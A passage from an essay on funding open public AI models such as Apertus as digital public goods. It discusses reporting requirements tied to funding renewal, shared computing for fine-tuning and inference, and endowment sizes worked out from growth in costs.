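Stinckwich and colleagues propose tying the renewal of funding to regular reports. They also propose giving digital public goods access to public computing for development, fine-tuning and everyday use.

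A funder would learn from regular reports whether anyone is still maintaining the model, which the original approval cannot show. But reporting can also discourage thorough testing. If the funder simply counts faults, a team that tests its model in 20 languages will look worse than one that tests in two, because it will find more of them. It would be better to ask how long serious corrections took, which languages the tests covered and how many known faults remain. Outcomes for patients are harder to report, since that information has to come from the ministries and clinics that use the model.

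The funder also has to decide how to respond to a bad report. If it stops paying altogether, users lose their safety corrections. It could instead stop funding new features and keep paying for corrections until another team takes over. Funders should also agree to accept the same report. If an engineer spends three weeks a year reporting to each of five funders, they lose almost a third of the working year they could spend on the model.

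There is a strong case for sharing computing for fine-tuning because it would cost little. Suppose 100 ministries each need 200 hours of processor time to repeat their fine-tuning after an update, and updates come twice a year. Together they would need 40,000 hours a year, or 2 per cent of what the main training runs for Apertus 1.5 used. At 1.50 dollars an hour, that would cost 60,000 dollars a year in total.

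Running the models costs far more. If each of the 100 ministries keeps four processors working around the clock, together they use about 3.5 million processor-hours a year, worth more than 5 million dollars. Sharing machines or using a smaller model could reduce the bill, but it would recur every year. A government that offers free computing needs to state whether the offer covers everyday use, and for how long. Otherwise, ministries that build a service on a two-year allocation could lose it just as staff come to depend on it.

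A model team that uses a shared supercomputer also needs to keep some hours in reserve for urgent corrections. Even if the computing is free, the team needs money to pay engineers and the clinicians who check answers, and without them it may be unable to fix a fault.

### An endowment for a model

An endowment avoids the need to renew funding. Donors give a large sum once, managers invest it, and the project spends a small share each year. Many universities spend around 4 per cent, expecting their investments to earn at least that much above inflation over the long run. At that rate, upkeep of 5 million dollars a year would require an endowment of 125 million dollars (5 million ÷ 0.04).

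This is less than the National Science Foundation and Nvidia have committed to the Allen Institute's five-year project, so governments could afford it. Raising it from donations would be hard. The foundation behind Wikipedia, one of the world's best-known websites, took more than five years to raise the first $100 million for its endowment.

The calculation assumes that the bill rises only with inflation. If it grows faster, the fund has to be larger from the start. With a return r after inflation and a bill C that grows by g a year on top of inflation, the sum required is C ÷ (r − g). For a bill of 5 million dollars and a return of 4 per cent, that gives:

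| Yearly growth of the bill above inflation | Endowment required |
|---|---|
| 0% | 125 million dollars |
| 1% | 167 million dollars |
| 2% | 250 million dollars |
| 3% | 500 million dollars |
| 4% or more | No sum is large enough |

For software like DHIS2, the first two or three rows are realistic, since most of the cost is wages. For a model that must be retrained to stay useful, computing could raise the cost well above the last row. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A public model need not match those models, but its developers cannot ignore them, because users compare it with the alternatives. If Apertus 2.0 is ten times larger than the first version and each yearly update takes ten times the computing, the yearly computing cost would rise from 3 million to 30 million dollars. With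 wages and testing costs unchanged, the endowment would have to be 800 million dollars.

Costs can also fall, because better processors and training methods make a model of a given ability cheaper to train each year. If a health ministry wants the same modest model with current guidelines and fewer faults, its share of the cost might shrink. The endowment therefore works best for a model whose users are content with steady quality, and worst for one meant to catch up with those of the leading companies.

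An endowment of 50 million dollars could cover the 2 million a year for engineers and testing, and a public supercomputing centre could reserve a fixed share of its machine for training the model. When the centre installed faster processors, the same share would allow more training. The endowment's rules should let its trustees move the money to another open model if this one falls too far behind. Otherwise, the fund could keep paying indefinitely for a model that hardly anyone uses.
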